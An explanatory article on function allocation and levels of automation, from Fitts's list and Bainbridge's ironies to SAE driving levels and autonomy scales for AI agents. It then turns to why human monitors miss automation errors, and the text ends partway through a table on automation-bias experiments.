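# Levels of automation and the principle that machines should assist rather than replace human operators

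## What does it mean for a machine to assist an operator rather than replace one?

Automation means giving a machine a function that a person used to carry out. Designers who automate part of a job must decide which tasks go to the machine and which stay with people, which engineers call function allocation. Since the 1950s, many engineers and psychologists have generally advised designers to build machines that support a person who keeps doing or directing the work, rather than machines that replace that person. This advice is the assistive principle. An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or answers for a system, such as a pilot, driver, doctor or programmer.

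In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. In the manual version, the doctor watches the screen and finds the polyps unaided. In the assisted version, software scans the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor still searches, and still judges whether a box marks a polyp or a fold of tissue. In a fully automatic version, the software would decide what is a polyp and which polyps to remove.

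Supervisory control falls between the aid and the fully automatic version. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. An airline pilot cruising on autopilot works this way, and so would a doctor who let software pick out the polyps but could overrule it. Stepping in well depends on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A doctor gets that awareness by searching every fold of the bowel, but may not get it by watching software do the searching. Researchers have divided the range from manual to automatic into numbered levels.

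### From Fitts's list to human-centred automation

Discussions of this question usually start with *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten American psychologists. They considered four possible futures for air traffic control: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control aided by better displays and computers. To choose among them, they compared what people and the machines of the day did well.

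| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
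| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines engineers might build. Read literally, though, their list settles function allocation by itself, giving each task to whichever does it better, person or machine. The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* treats the list as plainly out of date, since sensors and computers now beat people in several of the categories, and describes agreement on a replacement for it as elusive.

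A less famous part of the same chapter has held up better. Fitts and colleagues hypothesized that people are poor monitors, though they said this still needed testing in real workplaces. They called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and argued that human jobs should involve activity because it keeps people attentive, informed and in practice. They wanted machines to monitor people instead, for example with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has since described machines monitoring people as a once radical idea that became a cornerstone of system design.

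A second line of thought came from computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that when he logged his own working hours in 1957, about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding papers, converting other people's data and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over this clerical work while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. He also described the opposite arrangement, already visible in large military and information systems, where people did whatever designers had failed to automate and were "there more to help than to be helped". He expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions eventually, and guessed that it might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

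*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), the version of *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that Engelbart published a year later, defines the aim of augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. The measure of success is therefore what the person can do, which is not quite the same as what the person and the machine produce together.

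By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of an airliner's flight deck. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, wrote that the question had moved from whether designers could automate a function to whether they should. They credited an automatic warning of approaching ground with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, and they expected automation to save a lot of fuel. But they also described the crash of a Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft. It had a device that detected a loss of engine power on take-off and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, so that a hurried crew would not shut down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose caused the device to act on the healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left one, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

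Wiener and Curry also pointed out that a designer can automate either control or monitoring without the other. A computer can fly the plane while the pilot monitors, or the pilot can fly while a computer monitors. Fitts and colleagues had asked for the second design.

Charles Billings, at NASA, turned these worries into a design philosophy. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he defined human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators" towards stated objectives, a definition the National Academies later adopted. He reasoned that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the flight. To command, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably. The automation must monitor the pilot too, and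 each must know what the other intends.

Billings admitted there was no evidence that flying had become less safe. Accident rates in American air transport had stayed level or fallen over ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft. But he was troubled by a new class of accident that arose from interactions between crew and automation.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what goes wrong when the operator stays on as a backup. It is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck.

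Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit a human being. He may have given little thought to supporting these tasks, which consist of watching the machine and dealing with its failures, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced.

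An operator who mostly monitors an automated plant may be poorly prepared to take over from it. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth. Physical skill fades without use, so someone who has spent a long time watching the plant may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute for practice, since people come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act at once has no time for this. Something is probably wrong with the plant when a human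 has to take over, so the job requires more skill than usual.

Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments for the finding that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it expects the operator to check the computer's work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer works faster and uses more variables, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment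 was too poor to make those decisions, there is little reason to rely on it to approve them.

She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, because normal work no longer gives operators any practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

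Bainbridge's paper offers thin evidence. It is a brief review that relies on a handful of studies and some anecdotes, including one about a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Its strength is that researchers can check each step of the argument. The argument applies only where a person has to be able to take over. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

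She did not present assistance as a cure either. She wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. In one study she cited, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Software engineers have since applied the argument to people who supervise AI agents, as in the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*.

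### Five reasons for keeping the person

Defenders of the assistive principle often cite several benefits together, including better performance, safety when the machine fails, preserved skill, accountability and workers' livelihoods. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

One argument for assistance is that a person and a machine do the job better together. Licklider expected a partnership between person and computer to be much more effective than a person alone, but the machine alone might do better still. In medicine, for example, a proper test would compare the doctor alone, the software alone and the two together.

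Average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, which depends on rare events. Billings pointed to the engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989 as the sort of event that nobody predicts, and argued that people can cope with failures that designers never imagined. To support this claim, researchers have to study what operators do in real or simulated failures, and also count cases like the Nord 262, where the crew's response to a faulty sensor led to a crash.

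Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some ability to fly by hand. Airline trainers told Wiener and Curry that they could see this happening, and one training manager had doubled the en-route training time for first officers moving from a highly automated jet to an older one. Yet Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which anyone had cited lost flying proficiency as a contributing factor. If doctors who had worked with a detection aid found fewer polyps once it was switched off, that would show that their skill had faded. How much this matters depends on how often doctors will need to work without the aid, unless one values the skill for its own sake.

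Accountability is a different kind of claim because it concerns who ought to answer for the result. Billings treated the pilot's responsibility as an axiom of civil aviation and did not try to prove it. But evidence can show whether the person who answers for an outcome had the information, time and power to change it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that the phrase "human in the loop" now suggests safety in AI decision systems where nobody has specified what the human sees or whether an intervention has any effect.

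The last consideration is livelihoods, which include status as well as pay. Bainbridge observed that workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring held out for high wages as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified. The effect on livelihoods has to be judged from employment and wages, and this evidence can count against the principle, because a machine that assists one worker may eliminate another's job. Billings credited crew-centred automation with making it feasible to fly complex airliners safely with two people instead of three. Other equipment that assisted the pilots had already eliminated jobs, with automatic navigation replacing the navigator and better radios replacing the radio operator.

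### Keeping authority or keeping the work

The principle is also ambiguous about which role the operator keeps. On a weak reading, the operator sets the goals, can overrule the machine and is responsible for the result, but the machine may do nearly all of the work. On a strong reading, the operator still does a substantial share of the work. For example, a doctor who only approves the software's list of polyps satisfies the weak reading, but the strong reading requires the doctor to search for polyps as well.

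Official guidance has required both command and active involvement. *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, forbids designers to remove the user from command. A separate rule requires them to give users an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks", however much they automate, on the ground that nobody can stay aware of a system passively. Billings's chain also moves from command to involvement, but he allowed that involvement could consist of managing the automation, which falls short of the strong reading. Wilson and colleagues draw on a similar distinction between AI systems that drive the decision while humans intervene and arrangements in which humans decide with a machine's help.

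The five reasons do not all support the same reading. Accountability requires only that the operator have real authority. Preserving skill requires the strong reading, because people do not stay in practice by holding a veto. Protecting livelihoods mostly requires it too, since one supervisor can hold authority over many machines. If the reason is performance, the work should be divided in whichever way gives the best measured results, which could mean that no person is involved.

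Safety makes this question difficult. If Bainbridge is right, the weak reading tends to undermine itself, because an operator who has authority but no work loses the skill and situation awareness needed to use that authority. A designer who relies on a human backup then has to leave the operator some of the work or provide hours of practice in a simulator.

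## What levels of automation have been defined, and do they help designers?

The best-known scale of automation comes from a 1978 report on undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
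| 1 | Carries out the job once the person hands it over | Everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Choosing, with no duty to follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time before carrying it out | Stopping it |
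| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know | Reading whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Nothing |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed a reworded version that many later authors cite. In it, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. The upper levels are much the same in both versions.

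The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the assistive principle, because a level 5 computer waits if the operator is distracted, while a level 6 computer goes ahead. Level 6 still satisfies the weak reading of the principle, since the operator has time to stop the machine, but the strong reading requires level 5 or lower.

The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 6 are about who chooses and who can object, but levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards. A designer could want to change one without the other, for example by adding full reporting to a machine that nobody can overrule.

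### Four stages of automation

The 1978 scale is hard to apply to the colonoscopy software that draws boxes around possible polyps, because the scale is mainly about choosing actions. The software does a lot of interpretation but doesn't choose an action.

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels instead of one. The polyp software would score fairly high on analysis and low on everything else, since the doctor steers the camera, decides what to remove and removes it.

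They also proposed a procedure for choosing the profile. The designer picks the stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then considers whether the proposal would overload operators or leave them with too little to do, reduce their situation awareness, erode their skills, or make them complacent, so that they check the system less than its reliability warrants. The designer then considers a second group of criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. If the proposal fails on any of these criteria, the designer changes a level and repeats the evaluation.

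Suppose a hospital wanted software that selects polyps for removal unless the doctor objects. This might reduce the doctor's workload, but it gives the doctor less reason to search the bowel and less practice at judging what is there. A missed polyp may also become cancer, and an unnecessary removal can cause bleeding. A designer following the procedure would probably keep the automated analysis but return the decision to the doctor. Parasuraman and colleagues made a similar recommendation for air traffic control. They favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information, if it proved reliable, but wanted the computer only to make suggestions where decisions carried high risk.

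The procedure is a sensible checklist, but it doesn't specify how much loss of awareness a designer should accept for a given drop in workload. It also requires good predictions of how people will perform with a system that hasn't been built yet. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning repeat Harold Price's 1985 warning that the human performance data needed for function allocation methods "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

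Engineers still use the four stages. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, describe a grid developed by a team at Airbus Defence and Space that rates each stage from 0 to 5. They apply it to an arrival manager, software that works out when and in what order aircraft should land. They rate it 3 for gathering information and 5 for analysis. It gets a 2 for decisions, because it can preselect advice such as "lose two minutes" for the controller to approve, and a 0 for action, because the controller instructs the crew. For busier traffic, they suggest raising decisions to 3 and action to 4 and leaving the other two stages unchanged. The preselected advice would then take effect unless the controller vetoed it in time. A single number for the whole system would not show that only the later stages had changed.

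Mica Endsley and David Kaber published another widely used scheme in 1999. They split a task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. That allows 81 combinations, from which they picked ten: manual control, action support, batch processing, shared control, decision support, blended decision making, rigid system, automated decision making, supervisory control and full automation. In batch processing, for instance, the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries them out.

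The order of the middle levels is debatable because it isn't obvious whether level 6 or level 7 leaves the person with more control. At level 6, blended decision making, the computer selects an option and carries it out if the person consents, but the person can substitute their own option. At level 7, the rigid system, the person makes the choice but must choose from the computer's list.

Some researchers return to a single measure by combining stage and level into the degree of automation, which rises with a higher level and with automation of later stages. A system has a higher degree than another if it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one or more. It is harder to compare a system that analyses a great deal but only gives advice with one that analyses little but acts unaided, because the definition gives later stages more weight without specifying how much.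 When Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014, they ranked the degree of automation within each study. Researchers still dispute whether the measure predicts performance after a failure.

### The driving levels

The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, first issued it in 2014 as J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. The levels depend mainly on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design.

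| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
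| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

The driver watches the road at Level 2, and the system takes over that job at Level 3. A Level 3 user may stop supervising but must respond to requests for help and notice obvious faults such as broken suspension. A Level 4 system doesn't rely on a person as its fallback, so a passenger can sleep through a request to resume driving and the car will bring itself to a safe stop. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the example of this level. Systems up to Level 3 must disengage as soon as the user asks, but a Level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging.

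An SAE International level applies to whichever feature is switched on rather than to the car as a whole, so one car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 a minute later. The level also describes the role that the designers expect a person to play. Someone who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, in SAE's terms, and the car is still at Level 1. The manufacturer sets the level, and nobody can work it out from tests of the car alone, because two cars could behave identically on the road and have different levels if one maker expects the driver to supervise and the other doesn't.

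A higher level does not necessarily mean more advanced technology. The driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks at airports for decades count as Level 4. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles between human and system is separate from the conditions in which the system works, and that it put both on one scale for simplicity. A proper description of a feature therefore gives both its level and its conditions.

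The scale also leaves out some of the most clearly assistive devices in a car. A car could have warnings, automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance and still be at Level 0, because these devices only alert the driver or intervene briefly, and don't take over part of the driving for a sustained period.

As of 2026, no new edition had replaced the 2021 text. The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent and is still the published edition. ISO/SAE began work on a successor in August 2023 but has not yet published it. SAE International describes the levels as definitions, not requirements, but governments have based requirements on them. In 2026 China published the final text of its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China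 makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

### Levels for AI agents

Several groups have proposed levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or editing files. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

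| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads, and the agent helps on request | Directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Edits the plan or takes over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
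| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or needs permission | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning on this scale than in the rest of human-factors research, where a pilot supervising an autopilot is also an operator. On this scale, that pilot would be closer to an approver or an observer.

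Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, given to an agent whose model and tools stay the same throughout. At level 1, the user searches for sources and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. At level 3, the agent draws up a plan, asks the user to comment on it and checks its references with the user as it goes. At level 4, it shows the plan without asking for comments and interrupts only for things like a login or confirmation of the report's format. They argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, since a very capable agent can work at level 1 and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task.

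Other scales tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI grows more capable and general. At level 2 of that scale, the AI is a "consultant" that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues instead use "consultant" for the user at level 3, where the agent leads. A request for a "consultant-level" agent could therefore mean either arrangement.

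The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk-management scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and setting.

The certifier would need a way to measure the level, and the method Feng and colleagues propose is less convincing. They would run the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached a chosen success rate. The level would reflect the least user involvement it needed. But an agent may fail without a user because its designers made it ask permission, or because it isn't capable enough to finish alone, and Feng and colleagues wanted to keep capability separate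 from autonomy. A better model in the same product could therefore earn a higher level even if nobody had changed the user's role.

### Placing a coding agent on three scales

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a shop's refund program, which sometimes pays customers a penny too much. The agent searches the code, traces the fault to a rounding step, rewrites that step and runs the tests. It asks for permission only before it deploys the new version.

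On the 1978 scale, deploying the new version is level 5, because the agent acts if the programmer approves. The edits before that are level 7 if the agent reports each one, or level 8 if it reports them only when the programmer asks. The job as a whole has no level, and averaging the numbers would be meaningless. The scale also barely covers the search for the fault, which may be most of the work. Level 5 includes approval after a glance as well as approval after ten minutes of careful reading.

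The four stages of 2000 describe this work better. Gathering information, analysing it, choosing a repair and making the changes are all highly automated, but deciding to release the repair is not. This profile shows that the programmer is approving a change based on the agent's own diagnosis. But the agent repeats the stages, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon, because every failed test gives it new information to analyse and another change to make. A designer might get different ratings for the whole job and for each cycle. The stages also leave out whether the programmer can stop the agent halfway and redirect it.

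On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent is at level 4, with the programmer as approver. If the programmer changed a setting so that the agent had to discuss its plan and ask for advice along the way, it would move to level 3, even with the same model. Knowing this is useful when choosing settings, but the level doesn't show which parts of the work the approver can see or how much damage the agent could do. An agent that can edit one file and an agent that can delete the customer database might both be at level 4. Feng and colleagues treat the range of actions open to an agent as a separate property, which they call agency.

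None of the three placements shows whether the programmer reads the change before approving it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for level 4.

### Objections from airlines and engineers

Some airlines that tried to use levels of automation gave up on them. In 2013 a working group on cockpit automation reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration that several airlines had written policies with a strict hierarchy of levels. After training and flying with these policies, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy didn't exist.

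The trouble was that pilots combine features freely. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director displays guidance for the pilot to follow, the autothrottle manages engine power and the flight management system works out the route. A pilot can fly by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed, or let the autopilot steer while setting the power by hand, and neither combination is a higher level of automation than the other. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation.

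Jamieson and Skraaning, who quote the report, also give an example from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield-services company Schlumberger, said a technical group on drilling automation had spent five or six meetings on the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber. When Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the scales useful, nobody said yes.

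A show of hands at one workshop is weak evidence. The airline case is better because the airlines had put the levels into practice and then dropped them, but it is mostly evidence against using a single scale. If each function had its own levels, as in the four-stage model, the two autopilot combinations would just be different sets of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this reply. They think that as researchers add more hierarchies and let the levels change with circumstances, they will end up describing one situation at a time and have no general predictions to offer designers.

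### Changing the work, not dividing it

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more basic objection in 2002, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* "MABA-MABA", short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for Fitts's list. Dekker and Woods argued that function allocation assumes a fixed amount of work, so that giving a task to the machine simply takes it away from the person. In practice, new automation creates work that nobody did before. A person who no longer steers has to set up the autopilot, keep track of what it is doing and work out why it did something unexpected. Dekker and Woods thought designers should ask how people and automation can get along together, which they can't learn from a table of who does what.

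They were right about the new work. The coding agent's user, for example, has to write instructions and review changes. Parasuraman and colleagues had already recognized this two years earlier, when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their first group of criteria covers some of the effects of that change on people. The two sides disagree about whether a designer can predict these effects from the stage and level. Ruscio and colleagues concede that this is difficult. They note that raising the level at which a machine carries out actions can create a supervision task that didn't exist at a lower level, so the designer may overlook it when allocating the work.

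Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues turned the objection into a design method called coactive design. It starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a task. For each part of the task, the designer asks who could do it, who could help, and whether that help is essential or makes the result quicker or more reliable. The designer then works out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other.

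For the refund program, this would raise questions that the levels leave out. The programmer knows which customers have complained, and the agent may need that information to find the fault. The programmer also needs to see which changes the agent is least confident in before approving them. A designer could meet both needs without changing the agent's level on any scale. The drawback is that every task requires more analysis, and the result is hard to reduce to a label that a buyer or regulator could use.

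### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects instead to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He plots the two on separate axes, which gives four regions.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano playing, cycling, baking | Complex tasks that need human judgment |
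| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

Shneiderman recommends the top right corner for difficult and poorly understood tasks. Surgical robots, for example, can help surgeons make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. He doesn't put every task there, because an airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano generally want to do it themselves. He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, since its designers left it out of the manual and pilots weren't trained to override it. Excessive human control includes letting a drunk driver start a car, which a breath-test lock can prevent.

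Shneiderman's second axis helps correct the idea that a designer must always trade human control against automation. But some of the effect comes from adding up different decisions. The surgeon decides where to cut and the robot steadies the movement, so the operation as a whole has plenty of both. When a person and a machine act on the same decision at the same moment, one has to override the other. If a driver presses the accelerator and the car's software applies the brakes, adding a second axis doesn't help determine what the car should do. Sheridan and Verplank's levels were about that sort of conflict, and they still describe it quite well. Shneiderman's case also rests on examples, and two designers would find it hard to agree on exactly where a product sits on either axis.

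Critics of levels of automation disagree about what should replace them. Shneiderman attributes to Johnson and colleagues the idea that computers can be partners or teammates, and he rejects it. He thinks designers do better when they treat computers as powerful tools and keep responsibility clearly with people.

### Kaber's defence and the replies

David Kaber, who had devised the 1999 scheme with Endsley, responded to these criticisms in a 2018 journal article. He accepted many of them, including that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and that existing models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He proposed refining the scales with finer distinctions and doing research in more realistic settings. He argued that levels are useful to designers and that the field shouldn't abandon them before it has something better.

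Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model with poor predictive power isn't very useful, and that after 65 years the approach could no longer be excused as new. They doubted that finer categories would help if the underlying concepts were wrong. They also pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments pooled in 2014 had tested anyone other than students, which is weak support for advice about cockpits and power stations. The research on levels gave them no useful guidance when they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it.

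Sheridan's reply was modest, even though he had co-authored the original scale. EE World Online, which summarised the exchange, quotes him as saying that making a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected design to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Shneiderman notes that Sheridan had already remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

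Kaber's argument that levels of automation have no replacement works better for some uses than for others. Engineers have to write down what the person and the machine will each do, and Ruscio and colleagues defend levels mainly because they give people from different professions a shared language for this. A scale can serve that purpose without predicting anything. But choosing a level to keep operators alert or skilled depends on predictions that have often failed. If the scale is a poor guide, the lack of an alternative is no reason to follow it, and a designer would do better to build a prototype and watch people use it.

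The driving levels have lasted partly because they depend less on theory. They specify who is supposed to watch the road and who is supposed to take over, which manufacturers, drivers and courts all need to know. But defining Level 3 as a car with a person ready to take over doesn't ensure that the person will be ready.

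## Why do people miss errors when they monitor automated systems?

People monitoring a machine can miss its errors for several reasons. Their attention may fade over a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They may become complacent and check the machine too little, usually because other work is more pressing. Or they may follow the machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. People often confuse these terms, but the evidence for each comes from a different kind of experiment.

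### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, when radar operators in British aircraft were failing to notice German submarines. He designed an equally monotonous laboratory task. People watched a pointer like a clock hand move around a plain white background in regular steps, and reported its rare double jumps. Mackworth published the results in 1948. Detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

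Mackworth also found that an interruption, such as a telephone call or a half-hour break, reduced or eliminated the decline in performance, and so did telling people how well they were doing (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* calls the two main families of explanation underload and overload. On the underload view, watching is so boring that attention drifts. On the overload view, watching is hard work and drains a limited supply of mental resources. Early underload theories attributed the errors to falling arousal, but they couldn't explain why people find these tasks tiring and stressful. Later ones, based on mind-wandering, explain this better. Mackworth's telephone call is a little hard to explain on the overload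 view, since answering the phone isn't much of a rest. But it doesn't rule out fatigue, because a change of task might restore whatever the watching had used up.

Researchers also disagree about what gets worse during a watch. If watchers report a smaller share of real signals as time passes, they may have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or more reluctant to report anything doubtful. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more reluctant but no worse at telling the two apart. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a different task, with much more frequent events, and found that watchers did get worse at telling signals from harmless events.

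The dispute is still open. Klein and Feltmate point out that people on a long watch may stop attending for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep. They then report fewer real signals and fewer false alarms. This is difficult to distinguish statistically from extra caution combined with poorer discrimination, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

Mackworth's watchers had no automated system to rely on. The vigilance decrement would affect a guard watching an empty car park as much as an operator watching an autopilot, so it can't fully explain why people miss errors when they supervise machines.

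### Complacency and competing tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation to operate. The operators had to keep the aircraft on target by hand and manage its fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a low or high level for some operators and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

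After about 20 minutes, the operators with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than the operators with the variable one. High reliability can't be the only cause, because the constant condition also included a low level of reliability. People seem to have checked less once the routine's behaviour became familiar.

Operators caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. They missed failures only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. This distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, because Mackworth's watchers got worse even with nothing else to do.

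The operators may not have been doing anything wrong. A person with three jobs has to neglect something, and it's sensible to neglect the job that a machine is already doing. Calling this complacency assumes that they should have checked the machine more, but the right amount of checking depends on how often it fails and how much harm a missed failure would do. The operators with the variable routine had the same three jobs and caught more failures, so better monitoring was clearly possible. It's harder to say whether it was worth the attention, because this was a simulation where nobody could crash.

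### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied two kinds of mistake that people make with automated aids. In an error of omission, people fail to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one of their experiments. Eighty students flew a simple simulation in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and that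 the gauges and map were always right.

The table shows the average number of correct responses. Some of the entries follow from the reported error counts and totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
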